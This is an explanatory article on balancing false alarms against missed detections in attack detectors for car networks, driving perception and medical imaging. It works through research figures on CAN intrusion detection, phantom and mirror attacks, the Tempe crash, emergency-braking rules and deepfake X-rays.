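The researchers tested 12 detectors on nine collections of network traffic. In 43 of the 108 combinations, more than 90% of the verdicts were safe to use. High recall did not guarantee this. One detector caught 99.2% of attacks, but only 69% of its verdicts were safe to use because the scores of its few misses were scattered among those of harmless traffic. Another detector's misses made up 6.6% of all inputs, yet over 90% of its verdicts were safe to use because most of the misses fell within a narrow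 band of scores.

However, the 1% limit is much weaker than it looks, because it applies to misses as a share of all inputs, not of attacks. If fewer than 1% of messages are malicious, a detector that never raises an alarm meets the limit, and all its verdicts count as safe. A detector that flags everything also gets a perfect score, as one of the 108 combinations did. On a bus that carries 2,000 messages a second, the limit would allow 20 undetected malicious messages every second.

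The limit of 0.01 also belongs to a category of safety functions that act only on demand, which standards assess by the probability that they fail when needed. An intrusion detector is needed during an attack, so the matching requirement would be a recall of at least 99%.

None of the nine collections came from cars, and Gharib and colleagues concede that false alarms may be the worse error in some systems. The responses they consider are also fairly mild, such as switching off the car's connectivity or blocking certain network addresses. A driver who loses navigation because of a false alarm is annoyed but probably not in danger.

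### The case for putting precision first

Meyer and colleagues consider a stronger response, in which the network drops suspicious messages or changes its settings while the car is moving. A false alarm can then cause damage, so they conclude that a detector in a vehicle must have high precision. They accept that it will miss some attacks because no existing technology detects them all.

In their example, a control unit sends a message every 100 milliseconds, or 36,000 times an hour. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, this message alone causes one false alarm every 2.8 hours of driving.

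A whole bus is far busier. *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark* (Blevins, Moriano and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors on recordings from a real car whose bus carried about 2,150 messages a second. At 2,000 a second, a bus carries 7.2 million messages an hour, and an FPR of 0.001% gives 72 false alarms an hour, or one every 50 seconds. If 1.4 million cars, the number in Chrysler's recall, each drove for an hour a day, they would produce about 100 million false alarms a day. Limiting each car to one false alarm a year would require an FPR of about 1 in 2.6 billion, and the fleet would still produce more than 3,800 a day.

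The detectors in that test did not come close to such rates. The best of the four relies on timing. Control units send most messages at regular intervals, so messages arrive too often when an attacker adds forged ones. The detector raises an alarm when six messages with the same identifier arrive within 3.5 times the normal interval. It achieved 99.2% recall and 98.6% precision on data in which 3.9% of messages were malicious.

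Blevins and colleagues consider even this insufficient, and estimate that it would produce 1,821 alerts a minute. This is too high because they apply the 1.4% of alarms that were false to all messages instead of only the flagged ones. Their counts imply about 70 false alarms a minute, an FPR of nearly 0.06%. Some of these alarms may be genuine messages flagged because of an attack, so normal driving might produce fewer. But the rate would have to fall more than fiftyfold just to reach the 0.001% in the example.

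The harm from these false alarms depends on the response. Losing one sensor reading probably does nothing if the next arrives a tenth of a second later. But with so many false alarms, even very rare accidents matter. Suppose each car drives for 5,000 hours in its life and attackers target one car in 10,000. At 72 false alarms an hour, the detectors would block 3.6 billion genuine messages for every car under attack. If just one of those blocks caused a crash as bad as the attack, blocking would do no good overall, even if it stopped every attack.

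The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A detector that only disconnects the car from the internet can tolerate many more false alarms than one that discards messages to the brakes, although one every 50 seconds would be too many for either.

### Enforcing a complete traffic specification

Meyer and colleagues avoid false alarms by checking messages against fixed rules instead of estimating how suspicious they are. An earlier machine-learning detector they tried in a real car often raised false alarms. Their new method is for future cars in which a fast Ethernet network links the CAN buses. Designers of such a network must already specify the timing, size and bandwidth of every safety-critical message stream to guarantee that messages arrive on time.

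The network's switches can enforce this specification by dropping any message that is too long, arrives outside its time slot or belongs to no known stream. Each drop counts as an alarm. If the specification is correct and covers even rare situations such as a crash, normal traffic never breaks it, so there are no false alarms.

In ten simulated runs based on the traffic of a production car, the switches checked 3,166,150 messages and dropped none. This result alone does not show that the FPR is zero, because a system with an FPR of one in a million would pass the same test about one time in 24. On a bus with 2,000 messages a second, that system would produce about seven false alarms an hour. The case for zero false alarms depends on the specification being right. If the designers forgot to include a message that a unit sends only in an emergency, the switch would drop it during the emergency.

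Meyer and colleagues also define false alarms narrowly. They note that switches may drop genuine messages when malicious traffic disturbs the network, but they do not count these drops as false alarms. The receiver still loses the messages, and an attacker could cause such losses on purpose.

Any attack that stays within the specification gets through. The researchers simulated a compromised camera unit that sent three kinds of attack traffic in place of its video. The unit's network hardware spaced out the traffic to keep it within the permitted bandwidth, and the first switch dropped none of it. In one case, a second switch dropped a single message after other traffic had disturbed the stream.

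The method's much higher detection rate for altered CAN messages that cross the Ethernet network, 97%, reflects how the simulation altered them. The switch checks only whether these messages exceed the normal length, and the simulation gave the altered ones random lengths of up to 1,500 bytes, about 97% of which were too long. A real CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data, so a forged brake command with a permitted identifier would have the normal length and pass every time.

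The method does stop floods of traffic, and the researchers extended it to detect missing messages by adding a counter for expected ones. The extended system caught all but one of about 12,300 deletions, still without false alarms, in a timed stream of the kind that carries radar readings to the emergency braking unit. Meyer and colleagues present the method as only one part of a car's defences. It has almost perfect precision against attacks that disrupt the network, but very little recall against well-formed messages that carry false data.

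### Small changes that hide an attack

If a forged message has the right length and arrives at the right time, a detector has to examine its contents. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tests five machine-learning classifiers that do this. It uses ROAD, the same collection of recordings that Blevins and colleagues used, made from a real car on a dynamometer, a test stand where the wheels turn but the car stays in place. Of the 1.55 million messages used, 3.2% were malicious. The share is far lower in ordinary driving, since most cars never come under attack.

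Four of the classifiers use decision trees and the fifth is a small neural network. Each judges a single message by its eight data bytes, ignoring its identifier and timing. On unaltered messages, the tree-based classifiers had an FPR of about 0.2% and missed 11% of malicious messages. The neural network had an FPR of 0.09% but missed 25%.

At 2,000 messages a second, a false positive rate of 0.2% means four false alarms every second. Extra trees, one of the tree-based classifiers, had a precision of 93% on the test data. If one message in a million were malicious, the same error rates would give about 2,300 false alarms for every true alarm.

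Hossain and Moriano then changed the messages slightly to make the classifiers either flag harmless ones or miss malicious ones. Each byte holds a number from 0 to 255, and they changed it by at most 1 in some tests and at most 5 in others. They used full knowledge of the neural network to choose the changes, then tested the same altered messages on the tree-based classifiers.

These changes rarely caused false alarms. The highest rate was 1.8%, for the neural network on one set of messages, and every other result was 1.4% or lower. The researchers conclude that the classifiers are robust to induced false alarms, but that conclusion is too generous if an alarm triggers a block. At the 1.8% rate, an attacker who altered a message that a unit sends every 100 milliseconds would cause a false alarm about every six seconds. An attacker who knows the detector could cause them more often by sending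 only versions that set it off.

Hiding malicious messages was much easier. The table shows the share of malicious messages that three of the classifiers missed, before and after the strongest alteration. The first figure in each cell is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Attack | Random forest | Extra trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 0% → 33.0% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 4.1% |
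| False maximum speed | 2.8% → 52.8% | 3.4% → 19.2% | 24.5% → 21.3% |
| Reverse lights on | 1.7% → 92.7% | 1.8% → 50.3% | 11.0% → 45.5% |
| Reverse lights off | 43.8% → 99.7% | 43.3% → 99.7% | 63.1% → 85.6% |
| False coolant temperature | 30.7% → 66.7% | 30.7% → 66.7% | 100% → 100% |

The altered sets were smaller than the originals for some attacks, so small differences mean little. The coolant attack had only six altered messages. The neural network missed all six, but it had also missed all 88 unaltered messages, though Hossain and Moriano describe the result on the altered set as a complete failure under manipulation. Extra trees missed 99.7% of the altered messages that turned the reverse lights off, although they consider it the most robust classifier and put its miss rate "generally below 0.6".

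The paper also does not show that the altered messages would still have worked. A false speed reading is still false if it changes by five, but a small change to a byte that switches lights on or off could produce a different command. Some of the missed messages may therefore have been harmless.

Even so, the results support the worry about missed attacks, since small changes hid malicious messages far more often than they made harmless ones look malicious. A detector that only alerts someone can miss half of an attack's messages and still reveal the attack, because one flagged message may be enough. But if the detector has to block the attack, every message it misses reaches the brakes or the lights, so automatic blocking needs higher recall than alerting does, as well as fewer false alarms.

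### Turning fault handling into denial of service

CAN's automatic response to faults is much older than any intrusion detector. Each unit keeps an error counter and adds eight to it for each error in its own transmissions. If the counter exceeds 255, the unit stops communicating, a state called bus-off. This prevents a broken unit from disrupting other units' messages.

In 2016 Kyong-Tak Cho and Kang Shin showed that attackers can exploit this safeguard. As Serag and colleagues describe it, an attacker who controls one unit repeatedly interferes with another unit's messages until the victim's error count passes the limit and the healthy unit disconnects from the bus. The attacker needs no special equipment, and other researchers have since found faster versions of the attack.

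The error counter is in effect a detector with a fixed threshold and a fail-closed response. The bus-off attack induces a false alarm in it. Disconnecting the sender makes sense if errors come from broken hardware, but on a bus where any unit can interfere with any other, errors in a unit's messages do not show that the unit is at fault.

An intrusion detector that blocks messages could repeat this mistake. It can block a CAN message by deliberately causing an error while a unit is still sending it, so that every receiver discards it. But each error also raises the sender's error count, and the sender normally tries again. If the detector wrongly flags the contents of a message, it will probably flag every retry too, and 32 errors in a row are enough to take a genuine unit off the bus.

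Some researchers propose deliberately using bus-off to disconnect attackers. Serag and colleagues warn that this may be dangerous when the attacker has taken over a safety-critical unit that also sends genuine messages. If a compromised brake unit attacks the infotainment system, disconnecting the brake unit to protect the infotainment system makes no sense. Bus-off may also disconnect the wrong unit if an attacker elsewhere forges the brake unit's identifier. Even if the detector correctly flags the forged message, a response based on the identifier may shut out the brake unit.

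Researchers studying CAN have paid little attention to such dangers. Of the 107 papers on defences that Serag and colleagues classified, 88 mainly protect the integrity of messages and only five mainly protect availability. They found four ways to attack availability through CAN's message-handling rules, rated all four as easy to reproduce on other vehicles, and found no effective defence against any of them. Turning off automatic retries is an easy way to slow some of these attacks, but it does little against versions that do not rely on retries.

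### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity conditions for approving new vehicle types. It requires manufacturers to be able to detect and respond to attacks on their vehicles, according to Yekta, Loza and colleagues (2025) in *From ECU to VSOC*. ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard for cybersecurity engineering, also covers monitoring and incident response throughout a vehicle's life.

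Both deal mainly with what manufacturers must have in place, and neither appears to set a maximum rate of missed attacks or false alarms. Gharib and colleagues had to derive their own limit because they found that the established functional safety standards, including ISO 26262, have no specific requirements for classifiers either.

Manufacturers have responded by setting up remote security centres that collect logs from whole fleets. These centres can compare a car's logs with information the car lacks, such as its maintenance schedule. A series of failed diagnostic requests looks less suspicious if the car is in a workshop at the time. Yekta and colleagues note that many attacks are hard to tell from false positives without such information.

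Cars have too little storage and bandwidth to store and send every event, so engineers must choose which ones to log. Some diagnostic requests fail in normal use, so Yekta and colleagues propose raising an alert only after a certain number of failures within a set time. Any such threshold lets an attacker who stays below it go unnoticed.

A remote centre can use a much lower threshold than an automatic blocker because the centre's false alarms do not affect anyone's brakes. It cannot stop a forged brake command that takes effect within a fraction of a second, but it can discover an attack on a few cars and help the manufacturer fix the weakness before attackers reach the rest.

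## Driving perception: when a false alarm about an attack hides a real pedestrian

Cars that brake by themselves use programs that look for obstacles in camera images and other sensor data. If the program misses a pedestrian, the car may hit them. Attackers can also make the program report a pedestrian who isn't there, so researchers have built attack detectors that pick out fake objects for the car to ignore. If one of these detectors raises a false alarm about a real pedestrian, the car ignores the pedestrian and may hit them. Accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses therefore endangers pedestrians when an attack detector does it, even though it protects them in the program that looks for obstacles.

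### One program, two questions

Suppose a car runs a program 1,000 times to check its path before turning at a junction. A vehicle is in the path 100 times, and the program detects it 98 times. The path is clear the other 900 times, and the program correctly classifies it as clear 810 times.

If the question is "Is a vehicle in the path?", the program has a recall of 98%. Its precision is 52%, because 98 of its 188 "yes" answers are right. The two vehicles it overlooks are false negatives. An engineer could reword the question as "Is it safe to turn?" without changing the program. Recall would then be 90% and precision 99.8%, and the two overlooked vehicles would be false positives, because the program wrongly answered "yes".

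An engineer who wants to prevent collisions should therefore aim for high recall under the first wording and high precision under the second, because higher recall under the second would make the car turn more often, sometimes in front of another vehicle.

The two figures that matter for safety, a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 98%, reflect the same two mistakes. The precision is so high partly because the junction is quiet. If a vehicle were in the path half the time, the same program's precision on "Is it safe to turn?" would fall to 97.8%.

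In their templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. The claim that a detector "rarely gives false negatives" has the same problem until someone specifies what the detector is meant to detect and how the car responds to its output.

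| Question | If the answer is yes | Wrong "no" (false negative) | Wrong "yes" (false positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an obstacle in the path? | The car brakes | The car hits the obstacle | The car brakes for nothing |
| Is it safe to turn? | The car turns | The car waits for nothing | The car turns into traffic |
| Is this obstacle fake? | The car ignores it | The car brakes for nothing | The car hits the obstacle |

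### Phantom attacks

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) showed how easily an attacker can make a car brake for nothing. The researchers used "phantoms", images without depth that a driver-assistance system mistakes for real objects. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla Model X on cruise control slowed from 18 to 14 mph. The Tesla also stopped in the middle of the road after a stop sign hidden in a digital billboard advertisement appeared for an eighth of a second.

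The equipment costs a few hundred dollars. An attacker could fly the projector on a drone or break into an internet-connected billboard, and would leave no physical evidence at the scene. The tests are six years old, though, and don't show how current cars would respond.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which detected no object where the phantoms were. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which a detection by one sensor is enough to trigger braking. That policy gives the obstacle detector high recall and may well be right for ordinary hazards, but it lets an attacker who can fool the camera cause false alarms.

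The researchers' countermeasure, GhostBusters, checks road signs that the car has already detected. Four small neural networks each process one aspect of the image: the sign's surroundings, surface, brightness or apparent depth. For example, the surface of a sign projected onto a tree has the texture of leaves. A fifth network combines the four outputs and classifies the sign as real or fake.

GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any genuine signs in the test. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, also without rejecting any genuine signs. GhostBusters cut the attack's average success rate against seven programs that recognise road signs from about 90% to below 1%. The researchers chose the threshold to avoid false alarms because cars encounter millions of genuine objects.

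The detector made no false alarms in the test, but its true false positive rate (FPR) may be above zero. The test set contained 5,108 images, some of them phantoms. Even if every image had shown a genuine sign, a detector with a true FPR of 0.06% would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of making no false alarms. The genuine signs in the test also came from the same night-time drives as those in the training data, so the detector might do worse in daylight or in another city.

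If one sign in a million were a phantom, a false positive rate of 0.06% would make the car ignore about 600 genuine signs for each phantom it caught. Checking only objects that require urgent braking would reduce false alarms, but those objects are also the most dangerous to ignore.

The cost rule for single inputs is similarly strict. If ignoring a real pedestrian does 1,000 times as much harm as braking for a fake one, the car should ignore a pedestrian only when the chance that it is fake is at least 99.9%.

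### How often newer defences reject the real thing

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and each pulse that returns adds a point to a three-dimensional picture. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against an attack on lidar that needs only a roadside mirror. The mirror redirects the car's laser pulses to a real object, often the car itself, and the lidar places a copy of that object behind the mirror, where it may seem to block the road. In simulation, a car without the defence stopped for the copy in all 20 drives. In five more simulated drives, a second car was following, and it rear-ended the first every time.

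The filter deletes unusually dark points that seem to lie behind a large flat surface. Laser light can't pass through a mirror, so points that appear behind one are fake. They look dark because the light loses strength reflecting off the mirror, both on the way out and on the way back. In recordings of real attacks, the filter removed 96.3% of the fake object's points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were fake.

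It also removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points, or 0.002%. An object detector that found 3,296 real objects in the unfiltered data found only 3,275 after filtering, a loss of 0.6%. The false rejection rate is thus about 300 times higher for objects than for points, and the rate for objects matters more for avoiding collisions. If a car's obstacle detector overlooked one pedestrian in 1,000 and a filter then hid six in 1,000 of those it found, the car would miss about seven in 1,000. However, driving software tracks objects over several scans, so it can often compensate if an object disappears only briefly.

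These errors seem to occur mainly when there is a mirror. The filter removed nothing in 27 simulated drives without an attack. In two recordings of ordinary city traffic, it removed none of the 64,006 points that belonged to objects on the car's path. This is a big advantage when attacks are rare, because the number of false alarms doesn't grow with every mile of normal driving.

An attacker could still try to use the filter to hide a pedestrian by making the fake object appear next to them. When Bouferroum and colleagues simulated this, the filter deleted up to 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's. That is probably too little to hide a pedestrian near the vehicle, but it could matter more for a distant one, who has fewer points to begin with.

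Results for traffic signs vary much more. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes pictures, made with an image generator, that cars read as traffic signs but most people don't. The researchers tested several existing defences that look for suspicious areas in an image. The most cautious let 83% of the attacks succeed, and the car still recognised 97% of genuine signs. The most aggressive reduced the attacks' success rate to 44%, but the car recognised only 4% of genuine signs. According to the paper, the fakes look too much like genuine signs for these defences to tell them apart, and no threshold can solve that problem.

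A detector does better when the attack leaves a clear physical trace. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests one that looks for displays of near-infrared light, which cameras can pick up but people can't see. On more than 180,000 images, the detector passed 99.97% of genuine stop signs in daylight and every genuine 30 km/h sign. It caught between 55% and 99% of the attacks, depending on the display and the time of day.

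These rates apply to single images, but a camera takes many images of a sign as the car approaches. If it takes 150 and the errors are independent, an FPR of 0.03% means that about one genuine stop sign in 23 will have at least one image flagged. The car could avoid most of these mistakes by rejecting a sign only after the detector has flagged, say, a third of its images, and it would still catch most attacks. But a reflection that causes a false alarm in one image may well cause one in each of the next 20.

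Readers can't always tell from published figures how many genuine signs a detector rejects. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that its detector was right more than 99% of the time on 12,630 images, half of them altered. The detector made about 112 mistakes at the lowest reported accuracy, 99.11%. Depending on how many of those mistakes were genuine signs, it rejected between 0% and 1.8% of the genuine signs.

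Other defences make the sign reader harder to fool rather than rejecting suspicious images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) improves a method that covers parts of each image in turn, so that a sticker on the sign can't decide the result. Retraining two neural networks to cope with covered images raised their accuracy on signs with adversarial stickers by 8.1 and 11.1 percentage points, but lowered it on clean signs by 0.6 and 2.4 points. If every misread sign did equal harm, the retraining would be worthwhile only if at least 7% of signs had such stickers for the first network, and 18% for the second. These thresholds fall if attackers choose more harmful mistakes than chance would produce, but they probably still exceed the tiny share of real signs that anyone has tampered with.

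### The one-second wait in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. No attack was involved, but the crash shows the harm that suppressing false alarms can do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

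The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

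The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, and the human operator time to take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began, and she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the previous six seconds.

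When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within the braking limits that Uber had set. The software was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the crash. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 21 metres, so full braking at that moment would have stopped it just short of the pedestrian, or at least greatly reduced the impact speed. But Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, braking without the pause would have reduced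 the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, among the contributing factors. It also found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

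Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and let its own software brake as hard as its limits permitted even when braking could not prevent a collision.

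In pausing, the software was in effect using a reject option, and Uber could have defended this on the grounds that a trained operator was there to catch whatever the software missed. But she had only about a second to respond and no warning that she needed to.

Defences against fake objects can cause similar delays. Bouferroum and colleagues' filter holds back points in the direction of a suspected mirror while it checks whether they are fake. These points, about 5% of a scan, reach the driving software after 0.73 seconds instead of 0.13. A car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. If a real pedestrian steps in front of the suspected mirror, the car may detect them 0.6 seconds later than it would without the defence.

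Gentle braking while the software checks an object makes sense less often than one might expect. Suppose that ignoring a real pedestrian does 1,000 units of harm, and braking hard for a fake one does 1 unit. Gentle braking does 300 units of harm if the pedestrian is real, because the car may not stop in time, and 0.2 units if the pedestrian is fake. Gentle braking is then the best choice only when the chance of a fake is between about 99.7% and 99.97%. The car should brake hard below that range and carry on above it.

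### The hazard of braking for nothing

Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Drivers also rear-end cars that brake for good reason, so needless braking may explain only some of these crashes.

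*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) reports that most researchers consider attacks that hide a real object more dangerous than attacks that add a fake one, because hiding an object is more likely to cause a fatal collision. This is surely right for a single error, but false alarms have more chances to occur, since a car can brake for nothing at any moment and can miss a pedestrian only when one is in front of it. Even a small chance of a rear-end crash from needless braking adds up over billions of miles, and drivers annoyed by false alarms may switch off emergency braking if they can.

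The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, therefore tests for both errors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued it in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), new cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The false-activation tests check that a car doesn't brake hard for harmless things, such as a steel plate on the road or a gap between two parked cars.

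NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Carmakers asked the agency to reconsider, but it left the standard largely unchanged in November 2024. The head of their trade association said the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and do little for safety. The association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

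Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. In late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving this deadline to 1 September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA used the word "extends" in its headline, but the 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts the proposal. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected and manufacturers needed time to make it reliable and earn drivers' trust. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and says it puts all road users in further danger.

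The disagreement is about how soon cars can meet both requirements in ordinary traffic. The tests don't involve an attacker, so a car could pass all of them and still brake for an image of a pedestrian that somebody has projected onto the road.

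## Medical images: the argument from screening, applied to tampered scans

Doctors who screen healthy people for disease generally accept false alarms to miss fewer cases. A missed cancer may kill the patient, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years, because a patient with a clear result goes home. A false alarm usually leads to a second test that corrects it.

Attackers can alter a scan to hide a tumour or add one. The argument for sensitive screening tests also applies to detectors of this tampering, but less strongly, because tampering is much rarer than disease and an attacker who altered the first scan may be able to alter a follow-up scan.

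### The treatment threshold

Let B be how much a treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and H how much it harms one who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, treating gains p·B on average and costs (1−p)·H, so a doctor should treat when

p ≥ H / (H + B).

The threshold for treating a patient has the same form as the cost rule for detectors. Suppose that treatment gives a patient with the disease 19 more months of healthy life and takes one month from a patient without it. The doctor should then treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, which often means treating people who are probably healthy. Doctors already do something similar by intuition, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. They may treat malaria when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before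 giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

The rule dates from 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds. Suppose that, in the example above, a test catches 90% of cases, wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and does as much harm as losing a tenth of a month. The doctor should then do nothing if p is below about 1.2%, test if p is between about 1.2% and 29%, and treat without testing if p is higher.

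The 5% threshold applies only when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) discusses other assumptions, that the doctor aims for the best average outcome and that B and H do not depend on p. The second assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot. The basic rule also gives harm from treatment the same weight as harm from disease, which some patients would not do.

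### When finding more disease doesn't help

Critics of screening object that B, the average benefit of treatment, may be smaller than it looks because of overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Such a case counts as a true positive and raises recall, but treating it does only harm. If half the cases in the example were harmless, B would fall from 19 months to 9, and the threshold would double to 10%.

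Finding a dangerous disease sooner may not help either. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites a trial in which doctors tracked CA-125, a blood marker of ovarian cancer. Detecting a rise sooner led to earlier chemotherapy, but patients did not live longer.

The second test can also do harm. False alarms cause anxiety, and some lead to a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue from a healthy person. The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated screening. If 1.5% of healthy women get one at each screening and the errors are independent, a healthy woman who attends ten screenings has about a 14% chance of at least one.

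### More cancers found with no more false alarms

A better detector can avoid part of this trade-off. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening. The AI helped radiologists look for cancer and determined whether one or two of them should read each scan.

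Mammography screening had a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the false positive rate was 1.5%. AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

*AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Together with the sensitivities, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Each group had about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women, so precision was 30% with AI and 25% without. The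 AI improved both recall and precision, whereas lowering the threshold would probably have raised recall but reduced precision.

The trial doesn't fully answer the overdiagnosis objection. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which may be due to chance. The rest of the extra cancers were probably a mix of ones a later screening would have caught and ones that would never have caused harm, but we can't tell from these figures how many were of each kind. Interval cancers with unfavourable features were less common with AI, which suggests that at least some of the extra detections were useful.

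### Tumours added and removed

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes neural networks trained to add or remove lung tumours in CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. It also shows that an intruder could intercept and alter scans on a working hospital's network. An attacker might do this to harm a patient, force a politician to resign or defraud an insurer.

The researchers recruited three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. Each first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some were altered. Thirty scans had tumours added, 30 had tumours removed, and 20 were untouched. In a second trial, the researchers explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find signs of it in 20 more scans, ten of which were altered.

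| Attack | Success before the warning | Success after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 99.2% | 70% |
| Tumour removed | 95.8% | 90% |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about these rates. Its introduction gives 60% and 87% after the warning. Its detailed counts show that before the warning, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans with removed tumours, so the warning may have made no difference to how often they missed removals. The radiologists agreed that about a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy.

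The warning also caused false alarms. Between them, the three radiologists recognised only two of the 30 removals they judged, and reported five removals where nobody had removed anything. In another test, one radiologist examined ten scans of real cancers and ten into which a simple program had crudely pasted tumours. The radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also labelled three of the real cancers fake. Such a mistake could leave a patient with cancer untreated.

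### People and software against newer fakes

The networks in that experiment needed special training, but general-purpose image generators can now produce convincing X-rays from a written request. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them fake. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only seven of the 17 noticed unprompted that some images were fake. Once they knew, the radiologists correctly classified 75% of the images in a set with fakes from ChatGPT and 70% in a set with fakes from a specialised generator. More experienced radiologists did no better. Four general-purpose AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the ChatGPT set.

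*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists on X-rays from newer generators. The radiologists caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly called 7.6% of the genuine X-rays fake. They caught 56.1% of the fakes generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those based on a healthy person's X-ray. A fraudster could fake an illness in the same way, starting from their own X-ray.

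In that test 80% of the images were fake, so 96% of the radiologists' "fake" verdicts were right. If only one X-ray in 10,000 were fake, about one "fake" verdict in 1,700 would be right at the same error rates. Wang and colleagues warn that a "fake" verdict would be less reliable where fakes are rare.

Software generally detects fake medical images better than people do. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector with three medical specialists on wholly artificial images. The specialists classified 68% to 74% of the images correctly, and the detector classified 90% to 96% correctly.

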